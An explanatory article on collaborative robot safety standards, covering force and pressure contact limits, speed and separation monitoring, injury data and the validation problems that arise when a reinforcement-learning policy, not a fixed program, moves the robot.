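# What collaborative robot safety standards can and cannot teach about learning agents

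## How robots came to share space with people, and what a learning agent changes

An industrial robot is a programmable arm that moves along three or more axes and does factory work such as welding, lifting and assembly. For most of their history, industrial robots worked behind fences. In a collaborative application, people share space with a moving robot, and limits on the robot's speed, force or distance from a person replace the fence. International standards set out how to build such an application, but they were developed for robots that repeat a program somebody wrote. When a robot is trained by reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system improves its behaviour by trial and error, nobody writes its motions, and they sometimes keep changing after installation. How well the standards protect people around such a robot depends on how much their protections rely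 on knowing what the robot will do.

### From the fence to the shared workspace

The first industrial robot stored its movements as a list of steps. The American engineer George Devol filed the patent in 1954, and the robot, called the Unimate, began work in a General Motors die-casting plant in 1961, according to the American National Standards Institute's article *ISO 10218-1:2025*. Its designers meant it to move parts weighing up to 500 pounds at high speed. A machine like that cannot detect a person. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) describes how, in 1979, a robotic arm that retrieved parts in a US car plant struck and killed a worker, then kept running for half an hour before anyone found him.

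The remedy was to keep people out. In a fenced cell, an interlocked gate or a light curtain (a row of beams across an opening) stops the robot when somebody enters. A person who has to work inside with the power on, for instance to teach the robot a new task, switches it to manual mode. According to OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a chapter of the US workplace safety regulator's technical manual, the arm then moves at no more than 250 millimetres per second, and only while the person holds a three-position switch in its middle position. The arm stops if the person lets go of the switch or clenches it.

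A fence protects people even when nobody knows what the robot will do, provided the fence stands beyond the arm's reach and can stop a thrown part. But it also keeps a person and the robot from working on the same object, and some jobs are done better together. In one of OSHA's examples, a robot bears the weight of a heavy box while a worker steers it onto a truck, a job neither does well alone. OSHA first asks employers who want people and robots to share a space whether the task needs a person there at all.

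Engineers have a few methods for letting robots and people share space. In hand-guided control, the worker steers the arm directly, and the arm moves only while the worker keeps a control pressed. Speed and separation monitoring (SSM) uses sensors to slow or stop the robot so that nobody can reach it while it moves. Power and force limiting (PFL) allows contact but keeps the force and pressure below limits set for each region of the body. Many installations combine SSM with PFL, so that the robot runs fast when the space is empty and slows to a speed at which contact is tolerable when someone comes near.

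A monitored standstill keeps the robot still with its motors powered while a controller checks that it does not move. Once everyone has left the area, the robot can resume without anyone pressing a restart button. The 2012 US standard counted this as a fourth collaborative method, though OSHA notes that it works only in combination with one of the others. Part 1 of the current robot standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) classes it as a safety function, meaning one whose failure would immediately raise the risk of injury.

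### The layers of standards and the people who apply them

Machine safety standards come in three types. ISO 12100, a type A standard, applies to every machine and sets out how to assess and reduce risk. Designers identify the hazards, design them out where possible, guard against those that remain, and tell users about any risk left over. Type B standards cover one aspect of safety across many machines. ISO 13849-1 and IEC 62061, for example, cover the reliability of control systems that carry out safety functions. Type C standards cover one kind of machine, and ISO 10218 is the one for industrial robots. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) explains that a type C standard takes precedence when it conflicts with the other types.

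ISO 10218 has two parts because nobody can say how dangerous a bare robot arm is until it has a tool and a task. Part 1 is for the manufacturer and treats the arm as "partly completed machinery". Part 2 is for the integrator, who adds the gripper, the workpiece, the program and the surroundings. *Warning! Explicit Content* (Nelson Shea, 2025) explains that Part 2 applies to whoever does the integration. That includes the many companies that buy the equipment and put it together themselves, which tend to assume Part 2 doesn't apply to them. Nelson Shea led the ISO working group and works for the robot maker Universal Robots.

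The integrator makes sure a risk assessment is done before the robot goes into service. OSHA calls for a separate assessment for each robot, even if two identical ones are in the same plant, because their paths may differ or one may stand next to a wall. The employer must then keep the application as it was when it passed, by rechecking stopping performance and safety distances and by comparing checksums (short codes computed from the safety settings) to see whether the settings have changed since the last inspection.

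All of this assumes that the robot's behaviour does not change. OSHA calls a robot's pattern of movement predictable if the workpiece and the environment stay constant, but adds that complex programs contain rare movements that can still surprise people. With a conventional robot, there was little need to add that the program must stay constant too. The manual does mention artificial intelligence that changes a robot's programming in response to its sensors, and warns that it can create new hazards.

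### From "collaborative robot" to "collaborative application"

ISO published Part 1 in 2006, then revised it and added Part 2 in 2011. Lasse Kieffer, a Universal Robots manager who sat on the ISO committee, told Drives & Controls that collaborative robots were "not addressed in detail" in the 2011 edition. OSHA cites a clause of the 2011 Part 2 that leaves limits on power and force to a risk assessment, so Hartmann and colleagues overstate the gap when they write that the edition did not address collaborative robotics. An integrator in 2011 knew that contact had to stay below some limit but had to work out the limit alone. ISO (2016) provided numerical limits in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification (a step below a full standard) that supplements the two parts.

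The current edition of both parts of ISO 10218 came out in February 2025 after nearly eight years of work, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). Most of ISO/TS 15066 moved into Part 2. By September the United States had adopted the text as R15.06-2025, Wiley Industry News (2025) reported. The new edition is much more explicit. Hartmann and colleagues count 81 defined terms in Part 1, up from 38, and Nelson Shea puts the number of required safety functions at more than 20, up from "just a few". Separate work on a successor to the 2016 document on biomechanical contact thresholds began in June 2025, according to *Collaborative Safety*, a project entry at DIN, the German standards institute.

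The revision also dropped the term "collaborative robot", which the industry uses every day, from both parts. In Part 2, ISO (2025) gives the reason: "Only the application can be developed, verified, and validated as a collaborative application." To use ISO's examples, the same arm may carry a large box of paper tissues or a small hot metal bolt, and no property of the arm determines which is safe beside a person.

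ISO's definition of a robot application matters more for learning agents than the committee may have intended. It covers the robot, its tool, the workpieces, the supporting machinery *and the task program*. If a learned policy replaces the task program, changing the policy changes the application that somebody validated. ISO does not state this in the definition, but the definition is hard to read any other way.

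ISO 10218 covers industrial workplaces where the people present are working adults. It excludes homes, hospitals and places open to the public, so it does not cover a learning robot in someone's kitchen. For robots mounted on mobile platforms, it also excludes hazards from the platform's movement.

### What the injury record shows

Most of what we know about robot injuries comes from conventional robots. Layne, of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, searched the national census of fatal work injuries by keyword, because its coding system had no category for robots, and confirmed 41 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2017. In 32 of them, the robot made contact with the victim while moving under its own power. At least 24 of the deaths happened during maintenance. Written accounts of 17 of these describe the maintenance, and in 12 of those the victim was clearing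 a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting.

OSHA describes an accident of this type in which a service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. The clean sensor signaled the program to resume, and the arm struck the worker. Nothing had broken and the program ran as written, but its programmer had assumed that nobody would be standing there.

Nonfatal accidents appear in the severe injury reports that employers file with OSHA. In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024) found 77 robot accidents in these reports from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots accounted for 54 of the accidents and 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots mostly caused leg and foot fractures. Such reports almost never capture cases where a force limit works, because employers don't file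 a severe injury report when a robot bumps a worker's forearm and leaves a bruise.

Compensation claims also cover less serious injuries. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, identified 1,076 robot-related claims, 85% of them for medical care with at most a week off work. They coded 75.7% of the claims as "collaborative", but that figure is easy to misuse because it most likely covers people who worked near any kind of robot. The reviewers worked from accident narratives of one to three sentences, and in 55% of cases they could not tell whether the robot was in a cage. Their category included assembly, material handling, inspection and welding, and the data begin fifteen years before ISO/TS 15066.

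Claims fell by 51% over the two decades, and Suresh and colleagues suggest that better standards may have contributed. That is possible, but without reliable employee counts the researchers could not calculate injury rates, and the fall could equally reflect safer robots or fewer exposed workers. The records also don't show how often force limiting or separation monitoring fails in practice. Neither Layne nor Suresh and colleagues coded what kind of program was moving the robot, so their figures provide no information about learned behaviour.

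### What reinforcement learning adds

In reinforcement learning, a learning program called the agent repeats a loop. At each time step, it receives a description of the situation, called the state, and selects an action. The world changes, and the agent receives a number called the reward. For a robot arm that hands parts to a worker at a bench, the state holds the arm's joint angles and speeds and a camera's estimate of where the worker's hands are. (Strictly, this is an observation, since sensors capture only part of the true state.) The action is a set of joint speeds for the next fiftieth of a second. The reward might be +1 whenever the worker takes a part, minus a small amount for each second that passes.

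The rule that maps states to actions is the policy, written $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$: the probability of action $a$ in state $s$, given parameters $\theta$. In current practice the policy is usually a neural network, and $\theta$ stands for its many adjustable numbers. Training changes $\theta$ so as to raise the expected total reward,

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

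where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes early rewards count for more than late ones.

The worker's safety is not part of that sum unless a designer puts it into the reward. If a path close to the worker's face saves half a second per part, training pushes the parameters towards that path. A penalty for contact helps, but it enters the same sum, so enough saved seconds can outweigh a small chance of incurring it.

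A learning agent also has to explore. It receives rewards only for the actions it takes, so it can discover a better action only by trying one whose result is uncertain. Training algorithms therefore add randomness on purpose, for example by taking a random action a small fraction of the time or by adding noise to each motor command. This is harmless in a simulator, but it means that a real arm next to a person makes motions because their results are unknown. ISO limits Part 2 to hazards that arise in intended use and in misuse the integrator can reasonably foresee, and an exploratory motion doesn't clearly fit either description.

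How serious this is depends on when the learning happens. A **frozen policy** does all its learning before release, and its parameters never change afterwards, so the integrator can test the same network that will run on the factory floor. Unlike a written program, though, it has no list of positions to read through, and an input that wasn't tested may produce a motion that never appeared in testing. A network with a memory of past observations can also behave differently late in a shift, even though its parameters haven't changed.

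A **policy retrained in batches** is frozen between releases. The robot logs its work, and engineers train a new version on the logs and install it a week or a month later. Someone can test each version before it runs near people. Old test results do not automatically apply to the new version, because retraining can shift many parameters at once, and improving how the robot handles one part may change the arm's path when it handles another.

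With **online adaptation**, the parameters change while the robot is in use, perhaps after every handover, so there is no fixed release to test. The policy running on Thursday is no longer quite the one the integrator validated on Monday. If the agent also explores, it tries some motions near the worker in order to learn from the results.

Some protections hold whatever the policy does. If a controller separate from the policy measures the arm's speed and stops the arm above 250 millimetres per second, it does so whether the command came from a written program, a frozen network or a network that changed a minute ago. But an integrator might also record, from watching the arm, that it never rises above the worker's chest and so can only touch hands and forearms. One update to the policy can make that record false, even while the speed limit still works and the checksum of the safety settings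 stays the same. A single method can rely on both kinds of protection. A controller can cap the arm's force no matter what the policy commands, but the right cap depends on which part of the body the arm might hit, and that depends on where the policy sends it.

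## Limiting the force of contact

The contact limits in power and force limiting (PFL) apply equally to programmed motions, malfunctions and a learning agent's exploratory motions. To enforce them, an integrator has to calculate how fast the robot may move given its load, tool and surroundings, and a learning agent can change some of these conditions.

### Bumps, clamps and the table of limits

Contact is transient if a robot arm bumps someone's elbow and the elbow swings away, and quasi-static if the arm presses a hand against a table and keeps pressing. Many collisions start as transient and become quasi-static. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) describes a typical collision as a brief impact followed by pushing or crushing. It gives half a second as the dividing line between the two types of contact in ISO/TS 15066. The body tolerates a short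 load better than a lasting one, so the limits for transient contact are higher.

DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, lists a pressure limit for each of 29 points on the body, including the temple, the breastbone and the pad of the forefinger. It groups the points into twelve regions, each with one force limit. ISO adopted these values in ISO/TS 15066, and Zanella and colleagues report that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 keeps them unchanged. The table below condenses the list to the twelve regions. Its last column gives the stiffness of the spring that DGUV recommends for imitating each region in a force measurement.

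| Body region | Force, clamping (N) | Force, transient (N) | Pressure, clamping (N/cm²) | Stiffness (N/mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 130 | 130 | 110–130 | 150 |
| Face | 65 | 65 | 110 | 75 |
| Neck | 150 | 300 | 140–210 | 50 |
| Back and shoulders | 210 | 420 | 160–210 | 35 |
| Chest | 140 | 280 | 120–170 | 25 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 220 | 140 | 10 |
| Pelvis | 180 | 360 | 210 | 25 |
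| Upper arms and elbows | 150 | 300 | 190–220 | 30 |
| Lower arms and wrists | 160 | 320 | 180–190 | 40 |
| Hands and fingers | 140 | 280 | 190–300 | 75 |
| Thighs and knees | 220 | 440 | 220–250 | 50 |
| Lower legs | 130 | 260 | 210–220 | 60 |

For most of the body, the transient limits on both force and pressure are twice the clamping limits. This doubling does not apply to the head, and DGUV wants integrators to lay out the workplace so that the robot does not touch anyone's head.

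A contact has to stay below both the force limit and the pressure limit, and its area determines which one it reaches first. Behrens and Pliske (2019), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, describe a curve in which the permitted force grows in proportion to the area until it reaches the force limit, then stays constant. The corner of a metal part reaches the pressure limit first. A wide, padded surface can push hard without much pressure at any one spot, so the force limit has to protect the deeper tissue.

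### From a force to a speed

Stopping the robot when its sensors detect a contact shortens the time a person spends trapped, but it comes too late for the first impact. In *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, Han and colleagues (2024) struck volunteers with a pendulum and found that the force peaked, on average, 28 to 41 milliseconds after first contact, depending on the body part and the shape of the striking surface. In *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024) ran their experiments on a robot that reacted to contact within 100 milliseconds, which they say is in line with other recent methods. The arm therefore has to be moving slowly enough before it touches anyone.

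To find out how slow, ISO/TS 15066 treats the collision as two masses with a spring between them. The robot has an effective mass $m_R$ and moves at speed $v$. The body part has an effective mass $m_H$ and is at rest. The spring, of stiffness $k$, stands for the soft tissue. Zanella and colleagues set out the derivation step by step. The tissue is most compressed at the instant when both masses move at the same speed $v_*$, and conservation of momentum gives that speed:

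$$v_* = \frac{m_R}{m_R+m_H}\,v$$

The two masses now have less kinetic energy than the robot brought to the collision, and the difference is in the spring:

$$\tfrac12 m_R v^2 - \tfrac12 (m_R+m_H)\,v_*^2 = \tfrac12 \mu v^2, \qquad \frac1\mu = \frac1{m_H}+\frac1{m_R}$$

A spring compressed by a distance $x$ pushes back with force $F = kx$ and stores the energy $\tfrac12 kx^2$, which equals $F^2/(2k)$. Setting the two energies equal and putting in the highest permitted force gives the highest permitted speed:

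$$\frac{F_{\max}^2}{2k} = \tfrac12 \mu v_{\max}^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{\mu k}}$$

ISO/TS 15066 uses a rule of thumb for the robot's effective mass, $m_R = M/2 + m_L$, where $M$ is the mass of the robot's moving parts and $m_L$ is the payload (the tool and whatever it holds).

For contact with the chest, ISO/TS 15066 gives a transient limit of 280 N, a stiffness of 25 N/mm (25,000 N/m) and an effective mass of 40 kg. Suppose the robot's moving parts weigh 20 kg, roughly the figure for the KUKA iiwa, a collaborative arm, according to *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022). With a 2 kg payload, $m_R$ is 12 kg, $\mu$ is 9.23 kg and the permitted speed is 0.583 m/s. At that speed the chest absorbs about 1.6 J and compresses by about 11 mm. With a 10 kg payload, $m_R$ is 20 kg, $\mu$ is 13.3 kg and the permitted speed falls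 to 0.485 m/s.

The formula uses the relative speed of the robot and the person, but a controller sets only the robot's speed. Someone who walks briskly into a slow arm can still exceed the limit. Thumm and colleagues, like most researchers in the field, assume that people do not do this.

The formula also has a problem when the body part cannot recoil. For clamping, ISO/TS 15066 lowers the permitted force but does not change the masses. Zanella and colleagues object that a hand trapped against a table behaves as if it had infinite mass, so $\mu$ should rise to the full $m_R$. This correction makes a large difference for light body parts such as the hand, which the standard gives an effective mass of 0.6 kg. With the 12 kg robot from the example, the formula permits 1.35 m/s towards a free hand and 0.68 m/s towards a trapped one. The correction lowers the speed for the trapped hand to 0.15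 m/s.

### Where the limits came from

DGUV explains in its notes that the columns of the table have different origins. The pressure limits are based on pain and come from an experiment at the University of Mainz. The force limits come from a review of 180 published sources and instead mark the onset of injuries too slight for the lowest grade of the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which doctors use to rank trauma. The factor of two for transient contact comes from two earlier publications, which support a factor of at least two.

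DGUV's *Pain threshold map* describes the Mainz experiment. The researchers held about 100 volunteers still with vacuum mattresses and pressed a rounded square plunger, 14 millimetres on a side, against 29 points on their bodies. The force rose by 2 to 5 newtons per second until the volunteer pressed a button to signal that the pressure had become painful. The researchers collected about 9,000 usable measurements. The limit for each point is the third quartile of the thresholds, meaning that three quarters of the volunteers had reported pain at or below that pressure. A contact exactly at the limit would therefore hurt most people slightly.

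Behrens and Pliske call most of the limits in ISO/TS 15066 provisional. Their group in Magdeburg ran three further studies between 2015 and 2019, with a total of about 110 volunteers. To test clamping, they used the same kind of apparatus as Mainz. To test impacts, they used a pendulum weighing about 6.5 or 16.5 kg and raised its speed in small steps until the volunteer said "stop". They struck volunteers with the Mainz plunger shape and with a foam-covered disc 30 millimetres across, to separate pressure limits from force limits. Volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones so they would not tense up before a blow. The physicians ruled out tests on the neck muscle because nerves that control vital functions run close to it.

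Some of the limits that the group proposed from these data are much lower than the existing ones, and others are much higher. The group proposed 110 N for a blunt impact on the breastbone and 390 N for the pad of the forefinger, where the table allows 280 N for both. Its eleven-person control group repeated the Mainz clamping test and reported pain at far lower pressures. On the abdominal muscle, the 90th percentile was 49 N/cm² in Magdeburg and 335 N/cm² in Mainz. The Mainz figure is more doubtful, since the force recorded there was only 36 N.

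Han and colleagues tested impacts on 37 men aged 19 to 32. A pendulum of about 13 kg struck each man's upper arm and thigh, once with a wedge whose edge had a 5 mm radius and once with a broad cylinder, for 148 trials in all. The limbs were free to recoil, as they would be at work. The wedge caused pain at lower forces than the cylinder and twice left redness on the thigh, but nobody was bruised. The resulting limits were lower than ISO's and higher than the Magdeburg group's. Han and colleagues attribute the difference from Magdeburg's limits partly to the free limbs and larger contact surfaces. They included no women because too few applied, although women had lower thresholds in several body regions in the Magdeburg data.

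The choice of force limit affects the worked example more than the payload does. Increasing the payload from 2 kg to 10 kg cut the permitted speed by 17%. Replacing the 280 N limit with Magdeburg's 110 N would cut it by 61%, to 0.23 m/s.

### Disputes over the method

Researchers disagree about whether the limits should prevent pain or only injury. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* allows either criterion, depending on the risk of the application, and gives swelling or a small bruise as examples of where injury begins. Pain is the more cautious criterion. It is also easier to study, because researchers can stop a test when a volunteer reports pain but cannot ethically bruise hundreds of people. But pain thresholds vary from person to person and day to day, and robots that never cause pain may be too slow to be useful. Small studies suggest that bruising starts at about three times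 the force at which pain starts. Since permitted speed is proportional to force, an injury criterion might let robots move about three times as fast.

The half-mass rule has few defenders among researchers. How heavy an arm is in a collision depends on its posture and on the direction of the blow, much as a door is easy to push at the handle and hard to push near the hinge. *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020) reports impact forces on two robots that vary with the height of the collision and its distance from the base, although the rule assigns each robot a single mass. The alternative is the reflected mass,

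$$m_u(q) = \left(u^\top J(q)\,M(q)^{-1}J(q)^\top u\right)^{-1}$$

where $q$ is the list of joint angles, $u$ is the direction of the blow, $M(q)$ here is the matrix that describes the arm's inertia, and $J(q)$ converts joint speeds into the speed of the contact point.

The half-mass rule usually errs on the safe side. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) calls it conservative. Zanella and colleagues calculated that for a light arm, the Franka Emika Panda, the rule permits only 57% of the average speed towards the abdomen that the reflected mass would allow. But they warn that in some postures the reflected mass is larger than the rule's value, so the rule permits too much speed.

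Another objection, from Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi (2023) in *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint*, is that the formula treats every collision as fully inelastic, with no rebound. Zanella and colleagues answer convincingly that the force peaks when the tissue is most compressed, before any rebound, so rebound doesn't affect the peak.

The limits have a more serious gap for sharp edges, because the experiments behind them used blunt or rounded shapes. In *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects*, Kirschner, Micheler and colleagues (2024) dropped weights of 0.5 to 8 kg with sharp aluminium tips onto pig claws (351 tests) and chicken drumsticks (117 tests), as stand-ins for a trapped human hand. From these tests, Thumm and colleagues took a limit of 0.02 joules for a pointed corner against a trapped hand, compared with 0.49 joules for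 a blunt surface. The 12 kg robot from the example reaches 0.02 joules at less than 0.06 m/s.

Thumm and colleagues cite experiments in which hands that were free to recoil began to suffer serious skin injuries at 5 to 20 times the speed needed to injure a trapped hand. Kirschner, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database*, added 1,080 glancing impacts on pig feet that were free to swing back. They counted 27 skin cuts at an angle of 45 degrees and 80 at 70 degrees, and found that glancing blows injured less than head-on ones. Pig skin is an imperfect substitute for human skin because it is 1 to 6 millimetres thick, compared with about 2.3 on the back of a human hand, and slaughterhouses treat it with heat, which toughens it. Human skin may therefore cut at lower energies than the pig skin did.

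The last dispute is over whether any contact is safe if the robot moves at less than 0.25 m/s. Thumm and colleagues read the final draft of the 2025 standard as letting integrators assume so, but argue that the assumption fails for heavy robots and sharp tools. It can also fail for light robots. Zanella and colleagues calculate that the half-mass rule limits a Panda with no tool or payload to 0.15 m/s near the face. At 0.25 m/s, the same formula gives a force of more than 100 N, which exceeds the 65 N limit.

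### What carries over to a learning robot

The formula does not depend on why the robot moved. If a controller separate from the policy keeps the arm below 0.583 m/s, and the arm carries 2 kg with a blunt tool, a bump to the chest stays below 280 N whether the motion came from a written program or from random noise added for exploration. PFL suits exploration better than any method that relies on predicting the robot's path, because it makes unpredicted contact tolerable.

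Under DGUV's rules for measuring contact forces, integrators may count a limit on speed or force only if it is a safety function. Otherwise, they must switch it off or assume the worst case. This rule already covers a policy that has learned to slow down near people. Integrators may not count the learned slowing, so an update that removes it does not invalidate the measurement.

Researchers have also combined energy limits with learning. A virtual energy tank tracks how much energy the controller may still supply for motion, and once the tank is empty the controller supplies no more. Zanella and colleagues describe work in which a deep reinforcement learning agent learned its task within such a limit. Engineers set the starting amount, so the limit holds both during and after learning. It protects people only if that amount is small, because a tank with enough energy for any conceivable task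 also has enough for a dangerous blow.

The limits apply to each contact separately and do not cover repetition, though DGUV tells integrators to keep contacts to a minimum. An agent that explores beside a worker might brush the same forearm fifty times in a shift and stay below the limit every time. Zanella and colleagues note that existing standards do not address the strain from prolonged or repeated loading. An integrator would also have to limit the number of contacts or give the agent an incentive to avoid them.

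### What a learning agent can change

The harder problem is that the permitted speed is reliable only if the facts used to set it are correct. In a conventional application, the integrator knows these facts because somebody chose the part, the gripper and the path. An agent that chooses its own grasps and paths can change several of these facts while staying within the speed limit.

Suppose the integrator set the speed limit at 0.583 m/s for a 2 kg payload, and the agent learns to finish sooner by lifting a whole 10 kg tray of parts. The controller still enforces 0.583 m/s, but a bump to the chest now produces about 337 N, 20% over the force limit. The agent might also learn to grip a part so that a corner points forward. If the corner touches the breastbone over 0.2 cm², the transient pressure limit of 240 N/cm² allows only 48 N, and the permitted speed drops to 0.10 m/s. DGUV advises integrators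 to turn edges away from the worker during travel, but this advice is for paths that somebody plans in advance.

Clamping points make the largest difference. With the 12 kg robot, the permitted speed near a hand was 1.35 m/s if the hand could recoil and 0.15 m/s if it could not. A path twenty centimetres above a fixture leaves room for a hand, but if the agent finds a shorter path two centimetres above it, the same speed can crush a finger. Posture also matters, because a robot with spare joints can reach the same point with a small or a large reflected mass. Kirschner and colleagues found a posture in which a robot holding a screwdriver had a reflected mass of only 1.5 kg in the direction of travel, but training an agent only to be quick does not favour that posture.

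DGUV lists a change of program and a change of parts among the reasons to measure contact forces again. A robot that updates its policy after every handover would need new measurements each time, which is a validation problem.

The integrator can set the limits for the worst case, assuming the heaviest load the arm can lift, the most sensitive part of the body and a person who cannot recoil, so that it no longer matters what the agent chooses. This works, but it makes the robot much slower. Zanella and colleagues calculated the permitted speed for the Panda. It averages about 1.7 m/s if the controller is given the reflected mass at each moment and the information that the arm can only hit the abdomen and that the person can recoil. Without any of this information, the controller has to allow for a trapped face, and the speed falls to 0.10 m/s, about 6% as much. Thumm and colleagues tested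 a milder limit by recording six people doing five tasks and simulating a robot working beside them. Even with a constant cap of 0.25 m/s, the robot covered only 38.5% of the path that it would have covered without restrictions.

The worst case is also hard to determine. The 0.10 m/s figure assumes a bare Panda with no payload and blunt contact. At that speed, the half-mass rule gives the arm nearly 0.03 joules of kinetic energy, more than the 0.02 joules that Thumm and colleagues allow for a pointed corner against a trapped hand. If the agent can pick up anything on the bench, the worst case includes the sharpest object there, and for a blade or a hot part, reducing the speed may not be enough.

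A better option is to enforce the conditions that the speed limit depends on. A gripper that cannot lift more than 2 kg keeps the payload below 2 kg whatever the policy commands. Padding on the tool and a supply of parts with rounded edges fix the contact shape. Monitored limits on the arm's position can keep it below head height and far enough from fixtures to leave room for a hand. These measures restrict the agent, but within them it can learn any behavior and move at a speed well above the worst-case limit.

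Where the agent needs more freedom than that, sensors have to supply the missing information as the robot works. Zanella and colleagues favour controllers that track which body part is close and whether it could be trapped. They say that few factories use these controllers, partly because the technology is not yet reliable enough and partly because smaller firms want something simpler. Thumm and colleagues' SARA shield, a program that checks a learning robot's motions, distinguishes contacts that trap a body part from those that leave it free to move, but it must still be given the shape of the tool and the surfaces that could trap someone in advance. If the permitted speed depends on a camera's estimate of where a hand is, a wrong estimate can lead to an injury even when the force limit is correct.

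## Keeping a distance that allows a stop

Under speed and separation monitoring (SSM), the robot stops before contact, so the integrator needs to know how far away a person must be for the robot to stop in time. The integrator doesn't have to determine how hard the robot may hit someone, and so needs no table of body regions or estimate of which part of the arm might hit whom.

### Six terms and a worked example

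ISO/TS 15066 builds the protective separation distance from six parts, which Svarny, Tesar and colleagues (2019), in *Safe physical HRI*, define one by one:

$$S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

$S_h$ is the distance a person covers while the robot reacts and brakes. $S_r$ is how far the robot moves during its reaction time, before the brakes take effect, and $S_s$ is its braking distance. The intrusion distance $C$ is how far a body part can reach into the sensing field before the sensor detects it. $Z_d$ allows for error in the person's measured position, and $Z_r$ allows for error in the robot's.

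Suppose a person walks at 1.6 m/s towards an arm that is moving towards them at 1 m/s. The system takes 0.1 s to react, and the arm then takes 0.3 s to stop, travelling 0.15 m as it brakes. The intrusion distance is 0.2 m, and the two position errors add up to 0.1 m.

$$S = 1.6\,(0.1+0.3) + 1 \times 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.19\ \text{m}$$

The person walks 0.64 m of this distance, more than half. Better brakes therefore shorten the required distance mostly by reducing the time the person walks before the robot stops.

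A slower robot needs less distance. If the arm always brakes equally hard, halving its speed halves the braking time and cuts the braking distance to a quarter. The table applies this to the same robot, with distances in millimetres.

| Robot speed (m/s) | Person's travel | Robot's travel before braking | Braking distance | Intrusion and position errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1,120 | 200 | 600 | 300 | 2,220 |
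| 1.0 | 640 | 100 | 150 | 300 | 1,190 |
| 0.5 | 400 | 50 | 38 | 300 | 788 |
| 0.25 | 280 | 25 | 9 | 300 | 614 |

Even an arm that barely moves needs about 460 mm of separation, because the person covers 160 mm during the reaction time and the other 300 mm does not depend on speed. The same calculation can give the maximum speed for a given distance. With someone 0.9 m away, this robot may move at up to 0.65 m/s.

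Svarny and colleagues calculated how far a real arm, a KUKA iiwa, must stay from a person to be able to stop in time. At 1 m/s the arm took 0.43 s to brake and needed a distance of 1.17 m, while at 0.42 m/s it needed 0.60 m. Their camera software tracked single points such as the nose and the wrist, so they added an allowance for the parts of the body and the robot around each point. This raised the required distance between a person's wrist and the robot's tool to 1.33 m.

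### The assumed speed of a person

The 1.6 m/s figure comes from ISO 13855, the type B standard on where to place safeguards. The safety-equipment maker Pilz explains the rule in Drives and Controls' *Safety Standard EN ISO 13855 for the Positioning of Safeguards* (2025). The standard uses 2.0 m/s for a reaching arm and 1.6 m/s for a walking body. An integrator who starts with the arm speed and gets a distance above 500 mm may recalculate with the walking speed, but the new distance must be at least 500 mm.

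Before adding the supplements for intrusion and measurement error, a machine that stops in 0.2 s needs a distance of 400 mm at arm speed (2,000 mm/s). One that takes 0.28 s needs 560 mm at arm speed and 448 mm at walking speed (1,600 mm/s), so the integrator uses 500 mm. One that takes 0.4 s needs 640 mm at walking speed. The faster speed therefore applies to short distances, where someone can reach in quickly without taking a step.

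The intrusion distance depends on the sensor. A light curtain has gaps between its beams, and a finger or hand can pass some way through before it breaks one. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives this distance as $8(d-14)$, where $d$ is the thickness of the smallest object that the curtain reliably detects and both are in millimetres. For $d = 40$ that is 208 mm, close to the 0.2 m in the example.

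In Part 2 of the 2025 robot standard, the separation distance is in Annex L, which is normative, meaning that anyone who claims to meet the standard has to follow it. The annex with the force and pressure limits for contact is only informative. Part 2 also cites the 2010 edition of ISO 13855 by date, so only that edition applies, even though a new one had come into force in November 2024, three months before Part 2 appeared. According to Drives and Controls, the new edition adds a term for how far the hazard itself moves during a stop, including any acceleration before braking starts. The six-term formula already counts the robot's travel, so the difference is small for an arm at steady speed, but it is larger for an arm that might speed up at any moment.

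### Detecting people and restarting

While ISO was drafting ISO/TS 15066, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) built a prototype to try out the method. *A Testbed for Evaluation of Speed and Separation Monitoring* (Szabo, Shackleford and colleagues, 2012) describes laser scanners that measure the position and velocity of people and other moving objects. The system uses the robot's reported position and velocity to compute the required distance, then sends the robot a stop or restart command.

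Every step in that chain takes time. The scanner has to finish a sweep, and the robot reports where its arm was a moment ago. These delays belong in the reaction time, and in the example each extra tenth of a second adds 0.26 m to the distance.

The NIST group also addressed the hazard of an object or a person blocking a scanner's view, in *Integrating Occlusion Monitoring into Human Tracking for Robot Speed and Separation Monitoring* (Shackleford, Szabo and colleagues, 2012). The group combined several scanners and had the system monitor which areas were hidden from the scanners. A robot that shut down whenever anything partly blocked a single sensor would do little collaborative work.

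Joe Falco of NIST told Tech Briefs that his scanners tracked workers at ankle level, and that workers are harder to track when they stand close together. An ankle-level scanner also can't detect how far someone is leaning in, so the intrusion distance has to allow for an outstretched arm. Falco added that the standards leave the choice of sensor mainly to the integrator. NIST later developed measures of how well a system detects and tracks people, to help users judge whether it provides enough protection. *Performance Metrics of Speed and Separation Monitoring in Shared Workspaces* (Marvel, 2013) proposes grading failures by how much a volume drawn around the robot overlaps one drawn around the obstacle.

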